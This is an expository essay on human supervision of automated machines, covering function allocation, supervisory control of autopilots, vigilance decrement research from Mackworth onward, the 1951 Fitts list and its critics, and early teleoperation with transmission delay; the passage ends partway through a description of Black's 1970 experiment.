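# Function allocation, teleoperation and the limits of human supervision of machines

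## What a human supervisor of a machine is asked to do

Function allocation means deciding which tasks in a system a person does and which a machine does. Engineers do this, knowingly or not, every time they automate part of a job. They often give the machine the moment-to-moment work and leave a person to watch it and step in if something goes wrong. When an airliner is on autopilot, for example, the autopilot moves the control surfaces, but the pilot remains responsible for the flight, even though they may hardly touch the controls for hours.

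During the Second World War, radar, sonar and other new equipment led psychologists to begin the systematic study of people working with complex machines (de Winter and Hancock, 2021, *Why human factors science is demonstrably necessary*). Control engineers, accident investigators and cognitive engineers (who study how people think and decide when they run complex systems) later took up the work. Governments paid for much of this research. The US Air Force, Army and Navy, NASA and the National Science Foundation sponsored the committee that produced *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) commissioned *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control* (Pulliam, Price and colleagues, 1983).

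### The basic terms

Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003) describes three ways of allocating functions that the engineer William Rouse had distinguished. Designers can compare people and machines on each function and assign it to the better performer. This is the thinking behind the Fitts list of 1951, which has eleven statements on what people and machines each do better. Designers can also automate everything that technology allows and leave the rest to the person, or they can decide by cost and keep a person wherever a person is cheaper. The NRC includes the comparison of people and machines in its definition of function allocation, which aims to use the strengths of both and minimise their weaknesses.

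Inagaki objects that all these strategies assign each function permanently, although the designer also needs to decide when the human or the machine should perform it. An airliner's lateral navigation function keeps the aircraft on its route, and its vertical one manages climb and descent. Pilots usually handle both during take-off. In the climb they may keep the lateral function and give the vertical one to the automation. They often hand over both in cruise and may take one back before landing. If control could never move between pilot and machine, the designer would have to pick one of four fixed arrangements for the whole flight, and none would be practical.

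Teleoperation extends a person's ability to sense and manipulate things to a remote place. This definition comes from *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* by Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who worked out much of the field's vocabulary. The teleoperator is the machine at the far end, with its sensors and actuators. A pilot on the ground who steers a drone by joystick is teleoperating, unlike a pilot in a cockpit.

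In supervisory control, a person sets goals, monitors and occasionally intervenes, while a computer closes the control loop, meaning that it measures the result of each action and corrects the next one accordingly. An autopilot holding altitude does this continuously. It measures the altitude, compares it with the one the pilot selected, and moves the controls to reduce the difference. Sheridan and Hennessy call this the strict sense of the term. They also allow a broader sense, which covers a computer that only processes data for display, or that turns a brief command into detailed actions without checking the result. A flight director fits the broader sense because it computes where the nose should point and shows the pilot a cue to follow. Neither sense requires the person to be far away, but an arrangement can be both teleoperation and supervisory control, as when a drone pilot stops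 steering and sends the drone a list of waypoints to fly by itself.

De Winter and Hancock place supervisory control between manual control, in which a person moves the actuators and continuously watches the effect, and fully automatic control, in which a person at most sets an initial goal. They count dishwashers and elevators among the few fully automatic systems. Elevators once had human supervisors, though, and Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest case of supervisory control is an elevator operator who sees a passenger approaching and presses "door open" to reverse the automatic closing.

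Human oversight is the assignment of a person to monitor an automatic system and to correct, override or stop it. A person can have this duty without the means to carry it out. *Automatic Pilot Systems Approval* (1965), a circular from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, on how manufacturers could get an autopilot approved, noted that operating procedures required at least one pilot to monitor the aircraft and the autopilot at all times. To give pilots the means to intervene, the current US rule, *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* (eCFR), requires manufacturers to put a quick disengagement control for the autopilot on both control wheels, display the mode the system is in, and give each pilot a visible and audible warning after the autopilot disengages. In a 2016 change to *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems*, the FAA also replaced the job title "pilot-not-flying" with "pilot monitoring".

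### The supervisor's five roles

Sheridan took the word "supervisor" from the office, where a manager gives general directives and the staff turn them into detailed actions, then summarize what happened for the manager. Sheridan and Hennessy set out five roles for a person who supervises a computer in this way.

The first function is planning, which means deciding what the computer should control and when to switch it off. A pilot, for example, decides on the route, the altitudes and the phases of flight in which the autopilot will be on. Instructing is entering the plan into the computer, by typing in a route or selecting a heading. Monitoring is watching the automatic operation to check that it is satisfactory, and it includes small adjustments that leave the automation running, such as selecting a slightly lower speed. Intervening is interrupting the automatic operation, either to stop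 one task and start another or to take emergency action by hand. Finally, learning is using the experience to improve the next plan.

The supervisor's roles repeat at different speeds. Monitoring and adjusting form a short cycle. An intervention usually sends the person back to instructing, in a slower cycle, and what the person learns affects planning only after a long delay. A pilot might correct a speed setting within seconds but take months to discover that a certain descent profile never works at a certain airport.

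In a later summary, *Automation*, Sheridan lists six roles instead of five, placing the diagnosis of problems between monitoring and intervening. He adds that the proper human role in each context remains difficult to understand.

In 1984, the case for keeping a human supervisor was that people coped with non-routine situations far better than any computer-based controller, partly because nobody could write down in advance the equations for such situations or the criteria for a good outcome. The supervisor is there to handle unusual events, but Sheridan and Hennessy concede that no supervisor can follow everything in a complex, partly autonomous system. They also concede that the layers that make the system efficient in normal operation make its state very hard to assess when operation is abnormal. They observe that how much an operator checks depends on how trustworthy the system seems,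 which may differ from how trustworthy it is.

### Sharing control and trading it

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) distinguishes two ways for a person and a computer to divide a task. They share control if they work on the task at the same time, and trade control if they work on it at different times, with one handing over to the other. The report also introduced a well-known scale of ten levels of automation.

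A pilot who switches on the autopilot in the climb and switches it off before landing is trading control with it. The pilot can start an exchange by pressing the disconnect button, or the autopilot can start one by disengaging when it reaches a limit. The take-over is the moment when the person resumes control. Inagaki's example of sharing control is "supervisory override" on some aircraft, where a pilot who finds the autopilot's manoeuvre unsatisfactory adds force to the controls while the autopilot keeps flying.

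Whether control is shared or traded can depend on what counts as one task. Inagaki considers control shared when a driver steers and a computer manages the speed, because together they are driving the car. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) treats steering and speed separately, so a driver who uses adaptive cruise control has traded away control of the speed. Similarly, the pilot who keeps lateral navigation and hands over vertical navigation is sharing control if flying the route counts as one task, and trading it if it counts as two.

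De Winter and colleagues also complain that people in the field, including experts, use "shared control" for any arrangement in which imperfect automation needs a human. They prefer a stricter definition, in which person and machine must act together on a task that either could do alone in the right conditions. Warning systems don't meet it because the person still makes the decision and carries it out. The computers that stabilise certain military aircraft don't meet it either, because no pilot could keep those aircraft in the air without them. The terminology matters because someone who shares control is still doing part of the task when trouble comes, whereas someone who has traded control, handing the task to the machine, has only been watching and must first resume it. De Winter and colleagues link the familiar pitfalls of automation mainly to trading.

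### What has to go right in an intervention

To intervene successfully, a person has to notice the fault, understand it, choose a response and carry it out in time. *Improving Flightcrew Awareness during Autopilot Operation*, a policy statement the FAA first proposed in 1999, describes an incident in which this went badly and which the US National Transportation Safety Board began investigating in 1991. A transport aircraft was cruising at about 31,000 feet when the crew saw failure lights for the inertial navigation system. They cross-checked their instruments and found the aircraft banked steeply to the right. It lost nearly 10,000 feet and approached supersonic speed before they completed the recovery. It landed safely and nobody was hurt.

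Investigators found that an autopilot failure could roll the aircraft so slowly that the crew would barely feel it, which made the failure hard to notice. The lights that did catch the crew's attention belonged to another system, so they had to work out the real problem from the other instruments, and by then they had to respond urgently.

The FAA used to certify autopilots on the assumption that one of three things would alert the crew to trouble: their training and procedures, a dedicated failure warning, or the natural cues of flight, such as a change in attitude or engine noise. After several accidents and incidents, it concluded that the natural cues were not reliable enough alone. When ice builds up at low speed, for example, a pilot flying by hand may feel the controls respond differently, but a pilot using the autopilot may feel nothing until it runs out of control authority and disengages.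 The pilot must then suddenly take over an aircraft that is out of trim, close to a stall and aerodynamically degraded.

"In time" can be written as a simple condition. If *T* is the time from the start of the fault until recovery is no longer possible, the intervention works only if

*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(choose) + *t*(act) < *T*.

The tests in the FAA's 1965 circular covered part of this sum. Test pilots induced a malfunction and, after recognising it, waited before correcting it, for three seconds in climb, cruise and descent and for one second in turns or on a low approach. The aircraft had to stay within set limits on load and speed. The tests showed that an aircraft could tolerate a short delay after recognition. They did not measure how long recognition would take, and the delay in the 1991 incident came before recognition.

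A sequence of steps like this is also less reliable than any single step. Suppose a pilot completes each of the four steps nine times in ten, given success at the steps before it. The whole intervention then succeeds about two times in three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66).

The four steps help to explain the work, but they don't describe what goes on in a person's head, and people do not reliably go through them in order. A pilot may disconnect the autopilot first and work out what was wrong afterwards, and the way the aircraft then handles may reveal the fault. Other writers divide the process differently. "Situation awareness", which de Winter and colleagues explain as perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending them and anticipating what comes next, covers roughly the first two steps and a little more. Researchers for the NRC, the nuclear industry's regulator, reviewed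 the psychological literature and arrived at detecting, understanding, deciding and acting, plus teamwork, which a list written around a single pilot leaves out. The NRC puts almost the same five functions to practical use in a method for estimating the probability that a given human action in a plant will fail.

Dividing the supervisor's task into noticing a fault, understanding it and choosing a response gives designers a starting point. Sheridan and Hennessy wanted a system to alert the supervisor to failures, to present the information a decision needs, and no more, as clearly as possible, and to suggest courses of action or show their likely results. Alerts help with noticing, clear displays with understanding, and suggestions with choosing. None of these aids gives the supervisor more time when a fault develops very quickly.

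### Hits, misses and false alarms

Noticing is the easiest of the steps to measure, and the usual tools come from signal detection theory. Imagine a simulator exercise in which pilots check the autopilot 1,000 times. On 40 of the checks the experimenter has introduced a fault. These counts are made up for the purpose:

| | Pilot reports a fault | Pilot reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault present | 30 hits | 10 misses | 40 |
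| No fault | 48 false alarms | 912 correct rejections | 960 |

The hit rate is the share of real faults that the pilots reported, 30/40 = 0.75. The false-alarm rate is the share of fault-free checks on which they reported a fault, 48/960 = 0.05. Because faults are rare, even this low rate produces more false alarms than hits, so only 30 of the 78 reports (38%) are correct.

Behind the two rates lie two different properties of the observer. Sensitivity is how well the person can tell a fault from normal operation. The response criterion is how much evidence the person wants before reporting one. The standard model assumes that every check leaves the pilot with an impression of how odd things look, that the impressions from faulty and fault-free checks form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and that the pilot reports a fault whenever the impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity,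 written *d′*, is the distance between the peaks of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. With *z* as the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve,

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate) = 0.67 − (−1.64) ≈ 2.32

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)] ≈ 0.49.

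A positive *c* means the pilots lean towards staying silent. If they moved their threshold to the midpoint, with their sensitivity unchanged, their hit rate would rise to about 0.88 and their false-alarm rate to about 0.12. They would catch 35 of the 40 faults instead of 30, and raise about 118 false alarms instead of 48.

Designers of warning systems face the same trade-off. When the FAA proposed an earlier alert for autopilot trouble, several commenters replied that some of the listed conditions fell within normal flight, so a useful alert would be hard to design without frequent nuisance alarms. The FAA agreed that the alert needed careful design. Another commenter feared that crews would depend on the alert and monitor less. The FAA answered that alerts support a vigilant crew but do not replace one, and that pilots sometimes miss even overt cues.

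The false-alarm rate of a real crew is usually unknown, because nobody can count the occasions on which a pilot glanced at the instruments and rightly did nothing. Where an experimenter can count them, the false-alarm rate helps to interpret changes in the hit rate. If observers report fewer real signals as the hours pass, the hit rate alone doesn't show whether they have become worse at telling signals from background or just more reluctant to report them.

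## Wartime vigilance research and the Fitts report, 1943 to 1965

During the Second World War, British aircraft searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. On each long flight, a radar observer watched a screen for the small "blip" that a submarine made. The observers were well trained and had every reason to try hard, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched, leaving those submarines free to attack Allied ships. The Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, which the psychologist Norman Mackworth carried out. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies Press chapter on the work of tank crews, systematic research on sustained attention began with his work.

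Mackworth described his main experiment, the clock test, in an unpublished 1944 report for the Medical Research Council and the Flying Personnel Research Committee. *World War II and other historical influences* (Waterson, 2011) covers the Committee and the Council's Applied Psychology Unit in its account of the wartime work that preceded the founding of Britain's Ergonomics Research Society in early 1950.

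### The clock test

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a clock-like dial that he could control. Volunteers watched its pointer move round in small steps for two hours and had to report the occasional double step.

The volunteers' accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour of the watch and more slowly after that, according to the National Academies Press chapter. Other tasks produced a similar curve. Teichner's 1974 survey of vigilance experiments, cited in the same chapter, found that the decline ended 20 to 35 minutes into the watch, with at least half of the loss in the first 15 minutes. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement.

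Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent this decline in vigilance. A half-hour break, a telephone call in the middle of the watch, and telling people how well they were doing each helped. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review by psychologists at Dalhousie University in Canada of 75 years of research, describes these results, which suggest that missed signals are not simply due to a lack of effort.

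### What changes during a watch

Mackworth counted hits. It took until the early 1960s for psychologists to ask whether the observers' sensitivity or their response criterion was changing.

The British psychologist Donald Broadbent thought the decrement came from a change in the criterion, meaning observers became less willing to report a signal. He and Margaret Gregory tested this in 1965 with a light that flashed every 3.5 seconds. After each flash, volunteers judged whether it was one of the occasional brighter ones and how sure they were. Their sensitivity did not fall. In 1963, however, Jane Mackworth and Taylor had found that sensitivity declined steadily when observers watched a clock hand that moved smoothly and sometimes paused for a moment. Jane Mackworth later compared the smooth clock with the jumping kind that Norman Mackworth had used, and found lower sensitivity only with the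 smooth one. So a good part of the decrement in the original clock test may have been growing reluctance to press the key.

Raja Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that sensitivity falls when events come quickly and the observer also has to compare each one with a standard held in memory. He played people sounds at 15 or 30 a minute. Some listened for a tone inside a burst of noise, so each burst contained everything they needed to decide. Others heard a tone every time and had to notice when it was slightly louder than usual. Hits and false alarms declined in all four combinations of task and rate, as they would if the listeners had become more cautious, but sensitivity fell only for the people judging loudness at the fast rate.

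A larger analysis in 1995 suggested that loss of sensitivity was much more common. See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found a decline in most of the conditions, including many that didn't meet Parasuraman's two criteria. On average, sensitivity fell by 0.73 standard deviations.

Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that much of this apparent loss comes from the arithmetic. Modern laboratory tasks are often so easy that people make almost no false alarms. If they then become more cautious, hits drop, but false alarms have nowhere to go. Suppose an observer makes no false alarms on 1,000 signal-free events in the first half of a watch and none on another 1,000 in the second half, while the hit rate falls from 0.85 to 0.72. The formula for *d′* can't handle a rate of zero, so an analyst might enter half a false alarm, or 0.0005:

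*d′* (first half) = *z*(0.85) − *z*(0.0005) = 1.04 + 3.29 = 4.33

*d′* (second half) = *z*(0.72) − *z*(0.0005) = 0.58 + 3.29 = 3.87

An observer whose *d′* stayed at 4.5 and who only moved the threshold would most likely produce exactly these counts, even though sensitivity seems to have fallen by almost half a unit.

To get more false alarms, Thomson and colleagues asked people to pick out words for four-legged animals and mixed in some words for animals without four legs. When they analysed only the targets and these lures, they found a shift in criterion but not in sensitivity. The Dalhousie reviewers think Thomson and colleagues ignored large parts of the older literature.

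Simulations by McCarley and colleagues in 2021 support part of the argument. One popular measure of sensitivity fell when only the criterion changed, though another measure performed well.

In 1963 Jerison and Pickett raised the possibility that observers may also simply stop looking. Someone who looks away, dozes or daydreams for a minute reports nothing in that time. This lowers both hits and false alarms, which makes it hard to distinguish from a mixture of caution and lost sensitivity. In 2022 Román-Caballero and colleagues reanalysed a large set of data with a method that estimates such lapses separately, and found evidence for lapses rather than for lost sensitivity. The difference matters to designers because better incentives might help an observer who is reluctant to report, and a stronger signal might help one whose sensitivity has dropped, but neither does much for one who is not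 paying attention.

### Depleted attention or too little stimulation

One family of theories holds that sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource faster than the observer can restore it, so performance falls. If so, a more demanding watch should produce a steeper decline, and often it does. The decline tends to be larger when background events come faster. Jerison had people monitor three displays at once and found that their performance declined from the first signal, instead of after five or ten minutes. Fisk and Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until recognising a target took almost no effort, and their performance did not decline.

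The rival view is that keeping watch gives the mind too little to do, so alertness sinks or attention drifts to the observer's own thoughts. This fits Mackworth's experiment, in which a telephone call improved performance even though it gave the volunteer something else to do. It also fits experiments by Adams and colleagues in the 1960s, in which observers monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours. They missed many signals, but the decrement was small or absent, whereas a simple depletion theory would lead one to expect a collapse.

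The first view implies that designers should lighten the watch because attention runs down, and the second that they should add something to it because it is too dull. The National Academies Press chapter calls the conflicting results on complexity "perplexing". A finding by Loeb and colleagues may reconcile them, since extra mental demand helped only up to a rather low level, after which the decrement returned. Michael Posner suggested in 1975 that fast streams of events wear down the processing of those events, while slow ones reduce general alertness, in which case both theories could be right for different watches.

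Animal experiments make it harder to attribute all of the decline in vigilance to daydreaming. Melrose and colleagues compared people with jumping spiders over three periods of about four minutes each. People's detection rate fell from roughly 80% to 70%, and the spiders' fell from 57% to 40%. Spiders probably don't daydream, but the similarity doesn't prove that the two declines have the same cause.

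In 1978 Craig proposed that changing expectations could explain the decrement without fatigue or boredom. People who begin a watch expecting too many signals report too often at first. As they learn how rare signals are, they report less, until the number of reports roughly matches the number of signals, and their hits fall as well. Craig found strong support for this in 30 published studies. If he is right, some of the decrement is a sensible adjustment to a task that people had misjudged.

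### Laboratory watches and real jobs

Craig's explanation also strengthens an old complaint that laboratory watches are unlike real jobs. An experiment typically uses one display and one simple change, such as a brighter flash, while a working operator often has several sources of information and a more complicated judgement to make. The operator also has years to learn how often things go wrong, whereas a volunteer may be learning it during the experiment.

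In the 1970s, FAA researchers tried to make the task more like an operator's real work. They had 48 men watch a simulated radar display for a highly automated air traffic control system, with 4, 8 or 16 targets, for two hours. But the display still produced ten signals every half-hour, and few operators of a reliable system see faults that often.

This lack of realism doesn't necessarily make the laboratory results too pessimistic. People generally detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer, so detection on a real watch could be worse overall even if it declined less. Vigilance research also began with a decline in detection on real patrols, among trained people with a great deal at stake. The general finding that people miss rare signals deserves more weight than any particular laboratory curve.

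The 2025 Dalhousie review takes a similarly mixed view of the theories. It agrees with Broadbent, who decided in 1971 that no single theory would cover all the phenomena of vigilance. It finds some truth in each explanation and holds that several causes often operate at once, to different degrees in different situations. It also finds "a degree of unreality" in many of the experiments designed to test one theory against another.

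### The 1951 report on air traffic control

Mackworth's results soon reached people who were planning a real system. The US Air Navigation Development Board wanted a long-range research programme to accompany its plans for air navigation and traffic control, and it paid for *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), edited by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University. Fitts wrote it with nine other psychologists: Chapanis, Garner and Gebhard of Johns Hopkins University, Henneman of Virginia, Kappauf of Princeton, Newman of Harvard, Williams of Illinois, and Frick and Grether from Air Force laboratories. They visited control centres and manufacturers in the summer of 1950 and wrote the first draft during ten days in August.

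Most of the 84 pages concern practical matters such as displays, radio speech and airport lighting. The famous list belongs to a short chapter on what people should do in a future system. It begins with four possibilities:

- The system is fully automatic, and people only build and maintain it.
- The system is automatic, but people monitor it and take over in an emergency.
- Semi-automatic machinery does most of the work, and people routinely perform certain critical functions.
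- People keep primary control, with better computers, displays and communications to help them.

To help planners choose, the ten psychologists compared people with the machines of their day. This is the Fitts list, slightly reworded:

| People appeared to be better at | Machines appeared to be better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very small amounts of light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
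| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Performing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing very large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant at the right time | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
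| Exercising judgement | |

Some entries rested on measurements. On reaction time, the chapter cites an experiment in which pilots wore blindfolds until they were disoriented, then had to level the aircraft. They took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin moving the controls when they had only their instruments, and 1.35 seconds when they could see the ground. Fitts and his colleagues admitted that other entries were closer to informed opinion, and warned that nobody could foresee what future machines would do. The list in the summary at the front of the report also differs from the one in the chapter. It gives six abilities on each side, and has "memory" where the chapter has judgement.

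### The warnings that came with the list

The same chapter bluntly criticizes the second possibility, automation with a human monitor. Citing Mackworth, Fitts and his colleagues wrote that people with little to do for long periods become inattentive and bored, and sometimes fall asleep. An alarm when the equipment failed might not be enough, because a controller would need to understand the traffic at that moment and for a short time before it to make a sensible decision. The monitor would therefore have to stay alert and informed throughout, in a job they considered one of the worst for keeping anyone alert. They advised "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when the machines broke down.

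They concluded that jobs should give people active tasks, because activity keeps them alert, helps them follow the situation and preserves their skill. They also concluded that the tasks should be interesting in themselves. Elsewhere in the chapter they noted that a pilot who relied too much on the autopilot might lose some skill in manual flying, and that one who routinely used automatic landing equipment might lose the skill of landing by hand. Designers would then have to provide extra training for emergencies.

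The Fitts report proposed reversing the usual arrangement and having machines monitor people. Equipment should prevent pilots and controllers from breaking basic safety rules, for instance by assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways already worked somewhat like this, with people moving the traffic and automatic machinery guarding against collisions. Aviation did not generally adopt the proposal. In 1965, fourteen years after the report, the FAA's circular on autopilots still relied on a pilot to monitor the machine.

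The evidence for such a strong conclusion was thin in 1951. Mackworth had studied people looking for a small change on a dial, and a controller handling a failed computer faces a different problem. Fitts and his colleagues acknowledged that people did monitor electrical substations, and that in special cases a person might be more dependable than a machine. In their research programme, they treated the claim that people cannot monitor automatic equipment efficiently as a hypothesis to test in places such as power plants and military lookout posts. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, expected readers to dispute it.

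The Fitts report was also less critical of human operators than its warnings suggest. When disasters overloaded automatic telephone exchanges, the exchanges sometimes broke down completely. People who knew the work believed that human switchboard operators would have got at least some calls through. A person might therefore be a poor monitor in quiet times and still be valuable in a crisis. The report proposed giving operators active work to keep them ready.

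### Jordan, Chapanis and Fitts's own doubts

Later researchers mostly ignored the warnings and argued about the list. De Winter and Dodou (2011) collect the main objections to the list and answer them in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*.

Nehemiah Jordan made the best-known attack on the list in 1963. He accepted that the facts in its various versions were correct but rejected the comparison between people and machines. He argued that if engineers describe people in the terms they use for machines, they will find that a machine can do the described work better and end up trying to "design the man out of the system". Jordan thought people and machines were complementary, because people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are consistent but inflexible. Designers should therefore ask how the two can work together on a task instead of which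 of them should do it.

This is a useful correction, but an engineer who accepts that pilots and autopilots complement each other still has to decide which of them holds the altitude during the climb. De Winter and Dodou object that theories of complementarity do not explicitly answer such questions and are hard to prove wrong. Some later critics, notably Dekker and Woods, went further than Jordan and rejected function allocation altogether.

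Alphonse Chapanis, who wrote the 1951 report with nine others, published his criticism of its list in 1965. He argued that any general comparison of people and machines goes out of date because machines keep improving, and that the right division of work depends on costs and a society's values as well as on performance. Two countries could buy the same sorting machine, for example, and reasonably use it differently if one had high unemployment. Readers who knew only the list would not have known that the 1951 report also mentioned technical change, money, training and the length of controllers' careers.

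In 1962 Fitts wrote that he had fallen "into the trap of trying to make a list", and he called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

### Can a machine do anything we can describe?

Jordan's criticism rests on a paradox that James Reason summarized in 1987. A machine should do any task that can be described exactly, and a person should do the rest, because those tasks need human flexibility. A list comparing people and machines is then useless, because the two can be compared only on tasks that a machine should do anyway. Fitts had made a related point in 1962. If psychologists fully understood how a person performed a function, they would have a mathematical model of it, and an engineer could presumably build a device that followed the model. Where no machine could match a person, this showed only that psychologists did not yet fully understand how the person performed the function.

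The paradox works well for holding altitude, where the goal and the corrections are easy to write down and autopilots do the job better than pilots. Chess is a harder case because an exact description of a task doesn't supply a method that is fast or cheap enough to use. The rules of chess were completely explicit in 1951, and so was the idea of searching through possible moves, yet no computer beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997.

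The other half of the paradox also fails, because a machine can take over a task that nobody has managed to describe. Nobody has written down exactly how people recognise a face, but engineers have built programs that learn to do it from examples. In 2011, De Winter and Dodou already listed face recognition and lip-reading among the activities at which computers sometimes beat people.

Comparing people with machines doesn't require a theory of how people work. Mackworth could count missed signals without knowing why his volunteers missed them, and an engineer could put an automatic detector in front of the same clock and count its misses. Fitts's 1962 version of the argument is harder to refute because it assumes a complete model of how the person does the task. But for most jobs nobody has such a model, and even a machine that copied the person perfectly might cost more than the person.

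De Winter and Dodou reply differently, pointing out that the list includes induction, judgement and improvisation among human strengths. Nobody in 1951 could describe these abilities in mechanical terms, so in their view the list never treated people as inferior machines. That is fair to Fitts, but it doesn't fully answer Reason, who also left the ill-defined tasks to people. The reply also ties the human column to whatever machines could not yet do in a given year, which was Chapanis's complaint.

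### The list as a scientific theory

De Winter and Dodou think the critics have misjudged what the list is for. They treat it as a theory that explains which functions people have automated, rather than a procedure for engineers to follow. Its central claim is that designers automate a function when the machine performs it better. They then assess the list against six criteria for scientific theories:

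- Its assumptions are plausible, since performance is a main reason to automate.
- It is consistent with what psychologists know about human abilities.
- Readers can easily understand it.
- It is simple.
- It describes existing systems well, because machines mostly do the routine work and leave diagnosis and planning to people.
- It applies to many kinds of work and has held up over time.

De Winter and Dodou accept that the Fitts list leaves out motivation, fatigue, organisations and the possibility of passing a task back and forth between person and machine. Models that include more of these factors tend to apply to fewer situations. One model they discuss uses the driver's age, the car's speed and the curve of the road to calculate how long a car should wait between messages to its driver. It answers this narrow question precisely, but they doubt that the answer would hold outside the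 laboratory.

The defence explains why people still cite the list, but it has a weakness. Watching a reliable machine for a rare fault is repetitive and routine, so the list would assign that job to another machine, as Fitts and his colleagues recommended in 1951. In many systems people do the job anyway, and a theory of which functions get automated should explain why. The claim that the list has held up over time is also weaker now than it was in 2011, because it relied partly on computers' limited progress towards general intelligence.

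De Winter and Dodou defend the rest of the report more convincingly. Three decades before Lisanne Bainbridge made such problems famous as the "ironies of automation", the report described how hard it is for operators to take over from a machine, how their unused skills fade and how automation changes their work. De Winter and Dodou suspect that many people who cite the report have not read it.

In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, De Winter and Hancock (2015) asked whether people or machines were better at each of the list's eleven abilities. They surveyed 249 engineering master's students, who used an electronic voting system, and 2,948 online respondents from 103 countries. Respondents reversed three of the 1951 judgements, rating machines better at detection, perception and long-term memory, and agreed with Fitts on the other eight.

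The survey measured opinion, and respondents may have had very different machines in mind. A student thinking of a telescope and one thinking of a smoke alarm could give different answers about detection while agreeing on the facts. De Winter and Hancock add that the 1951 report had anticipated some of the reversals. It noted, for instance, that instruments could respond to wavelengths that human eyes and ears cannot. Neither group was asked whether people or machines are better at monitoring, because monitoring is not among the eleven statements.

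## Remote manipulators and the invention of supervisory control, 1945 to 1978

In the 1940s, people who handled highly radioactive material had to lift, pour and assemble things from behind thick shielding. Late in the decade, Raymond Goertz, an engineer at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, built a pair of linked mechanical arms for this work. The operator held one arm, the master, outside the radioactive cell, and the other arm, the slave, copied its movements inside. The linkage transmitted force in both directions, so an operator who pressed the slave arm against a table felt the resistance. By the mid-1950s, Goertz's group had replaced the linkage with motors and wires, which allowed the arms to be much farther apart.

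The operator guided every movement of these arms and saw and felt the result at once, so there was no automatic system to monitor or take over from. The Fitts report of 1951 recommended this kind of active work. Such work became much harder to arrange when engineers began planning to use remote arms on the Moon and the sea floor.

### The delay between a command and its effect

A radio signal takes more than a second to reach the Moon, and the picture of the result takes as long to come back. According to Black's *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (1970), the round trip took five to six seconds with relay satellites on the route. Delays can be as long at sea, because radio hardly penetrates seawater and a vehicle without a cable has to communicate by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres a second. If the vehicle is three kilometres away, its operator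 waits at least four seconds to see the effect of a command.

McCandlish (1967) recalls in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* that some engineers had supposed such a delay would make remote manipulation impossible. Sheridan and his doctoral student William Ferrell tested this at MIT and published their first results in 1963. Ferrell used what he called a "minimal manipulator", which could move in two directions and grasp. It was position-controlled, meaning that the remote hand went wherever the operator put the control. The tasks were simple but required considerable accuracy.

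Operators could complete manipulation tasks despite a transmission delay. Ferrell (1965) reports in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* that most operators spontaneously adopted a strategy he named "move and wait". They made a movement without feedback, held still until the picture caught up, and then made the next one. An operator who keeps moving during the delay is responding to an old picture, and may be correcting an error they have already corrected.

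Operators waited so consistently that Ferrell could predict how long a task would take with a delay from measurements made without one. He needed the completion time without delay, the number of separate moves made without feedback, and the length of the delay. In symbols, the rule is roughly

*T* ≈ *T*₀ + *N*(*D* + *r*),

where *T* is the completion time with delay, *T*₀ is the time without it, *N* is the number of waits, *D* is the round-trip delay and *r* is the little extra time that each wait costs, for instance because the operator takes a moment to react to the new picture.

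Suppose a task takes 6 seconds without delay and requires 14 waits, and that *r* is 0.3 seconds. With a delay of 3.5 seconds,

*T* ≈ 6 + 14 × (3.5 + 0.3) = 59.2 seconds.

The task takes almost ten times as long, and the operator spends 49 of the 59 seconds simply waiting for the picture.

Ferrell found that the number of waits rose linearly with the difficulty of the task, which he measured as the logarithm of the distance to be moved divided by the error allowed at the end. With logarithms to base 2, moving an object 6.4 inches to within half an inch has a difficulty of log₂(12.8), or about 3.7. Reducing the allowed error to an eighth of an inch raises the difficulty to about 5.7. Each halving of the allowed error therefore added about the same number of waits.

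### Black's test with a more capable arm

Ferrell's manipulator was much simpler than the arms in use. In 1970 James Black, another of Sheridan's students, repeated the test with an Argonne E-2, an electric master-slave arm with six degrees of freedom. It could move in three directions and turn about three axes, almost like a human arm.

Black created the delay with videotape. One machine recorded the camera's picture, and the tape then ran to a second machine that played it back. The recording and playback heads were 26.25 inches apart and the tape moved at 7.5 inches a second, so the operator saw everything 3.5 seconds late. Black hung drapes around the controls to hide the real arm and played noise through headphones to cover its sounds. He also switched off the force feedback.

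Three students, who had never used a remote manipulator, practised for four and a half hours each. They then stacked one block on another, moved a peg from one hole to another, and fitted a plate with a hole over an upright peg. Each task had an easy version and a precise one. The blocks were 1.5 or 0.5 inches wide, and the half-inch pegs had to fit holes 1 inch or 0.625 inches across. Each student did every version ten times with the delay and ten times without it, for a total of 360 trials.

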